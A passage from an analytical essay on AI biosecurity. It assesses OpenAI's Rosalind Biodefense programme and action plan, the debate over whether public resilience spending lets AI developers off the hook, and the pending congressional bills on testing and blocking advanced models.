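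OpenAI has mainly offered access to its technology. In May 2026 it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives approved developers sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind, its model for biologists. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI's announcement, names several partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how AI could help it choose and test possible treatments, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use the model to screen altered enzymes. CEPI will get access for its work on developing vaccines faster. The announcement describes what the partners hope to do but reports no treatment, vaccine or warning system that the model has improved.

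The action plan that OpenAI published on 4 June is broader, with five parts: give trusted defenders access to AI, speed up medical countermeasures, build early warning systems, strengthen diagnostics and emergency response, and measure the results. OpenAI asks readers to judge its work by whether institutions become stronger, warnings come earlier and countermeasures work better. Those are fair criteria, but the plan includes no dates, budgets or numerical targets for meeting them. OpenAI also promises to measure both where AI helps and where it increases the risk of misuse, which would be valuable because nobody else has good figures on how the two compare.

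By December 2026, OpenAI and its foundation had made a large pledge and at least one substantial grant, and had formed several partnerships. They had not yet shown that society could detect or stop an outbreak any faster. Six months is too short a time to expect that, but the delay matters because Altman himself had said that blocking would not last much longer.

### Whether resilience lets companies off

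Critics can fairly say that resilience shifts responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the public that bears it. A developer earns money from a model, while hospitals, taxpayers and DNA sellers pay for the precautions. The June letter fits this pattern because the heads of the leading AI companies were among the signatories, but its demands applied to a different industry.

Altman has denied that this is his intention. On the April panel he said that the need for outside defences "doesn't get us off the hook in any way" for building safe systems. In March he wrote, as quoted by Business Today (2026), that no company could sufficiently reduce the new threats on its own and that "we will need a society-wide response". He is right about that. Even if OpenAI closed tomorrow, other developers' models would still be available and natural viruses would still spread, so the public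 needs better detection and cleaner air.

The need for public defences still leaves open who should pay for them and which rules developers should follow. Governments often make an industry pay towards the risks it creates, as they do with nuclear power and oil transport. A foundation making a voluntary donation, by contrast, chooses the amount and can stop. Altman's argument would be more convincing if OpenAI also supported binding obligations on itself, but its support for the Illinois liability shield suggests that it does not.

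Better defences could also make AI companies less careful. A developer that can point to a national warning system may feel less need to delay a release. The effect is probably small for now, since a company whose model helped cause an epidemic would face ruin regardless of any grants its foundation had made. It would become more serious if politicians accepted spending on resilience as a substitute for safeguards. *Deterrence by Resilience* avoids this substitution by treating prevention, including the control of risks from general AI models, as part of the same framework as detection and response.

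Transformer's December 2026 survey, *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three major proposals before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions. That liability may not cover cases where a person deliberately uses a model to make a weapon. None of the bills is law, and none could recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
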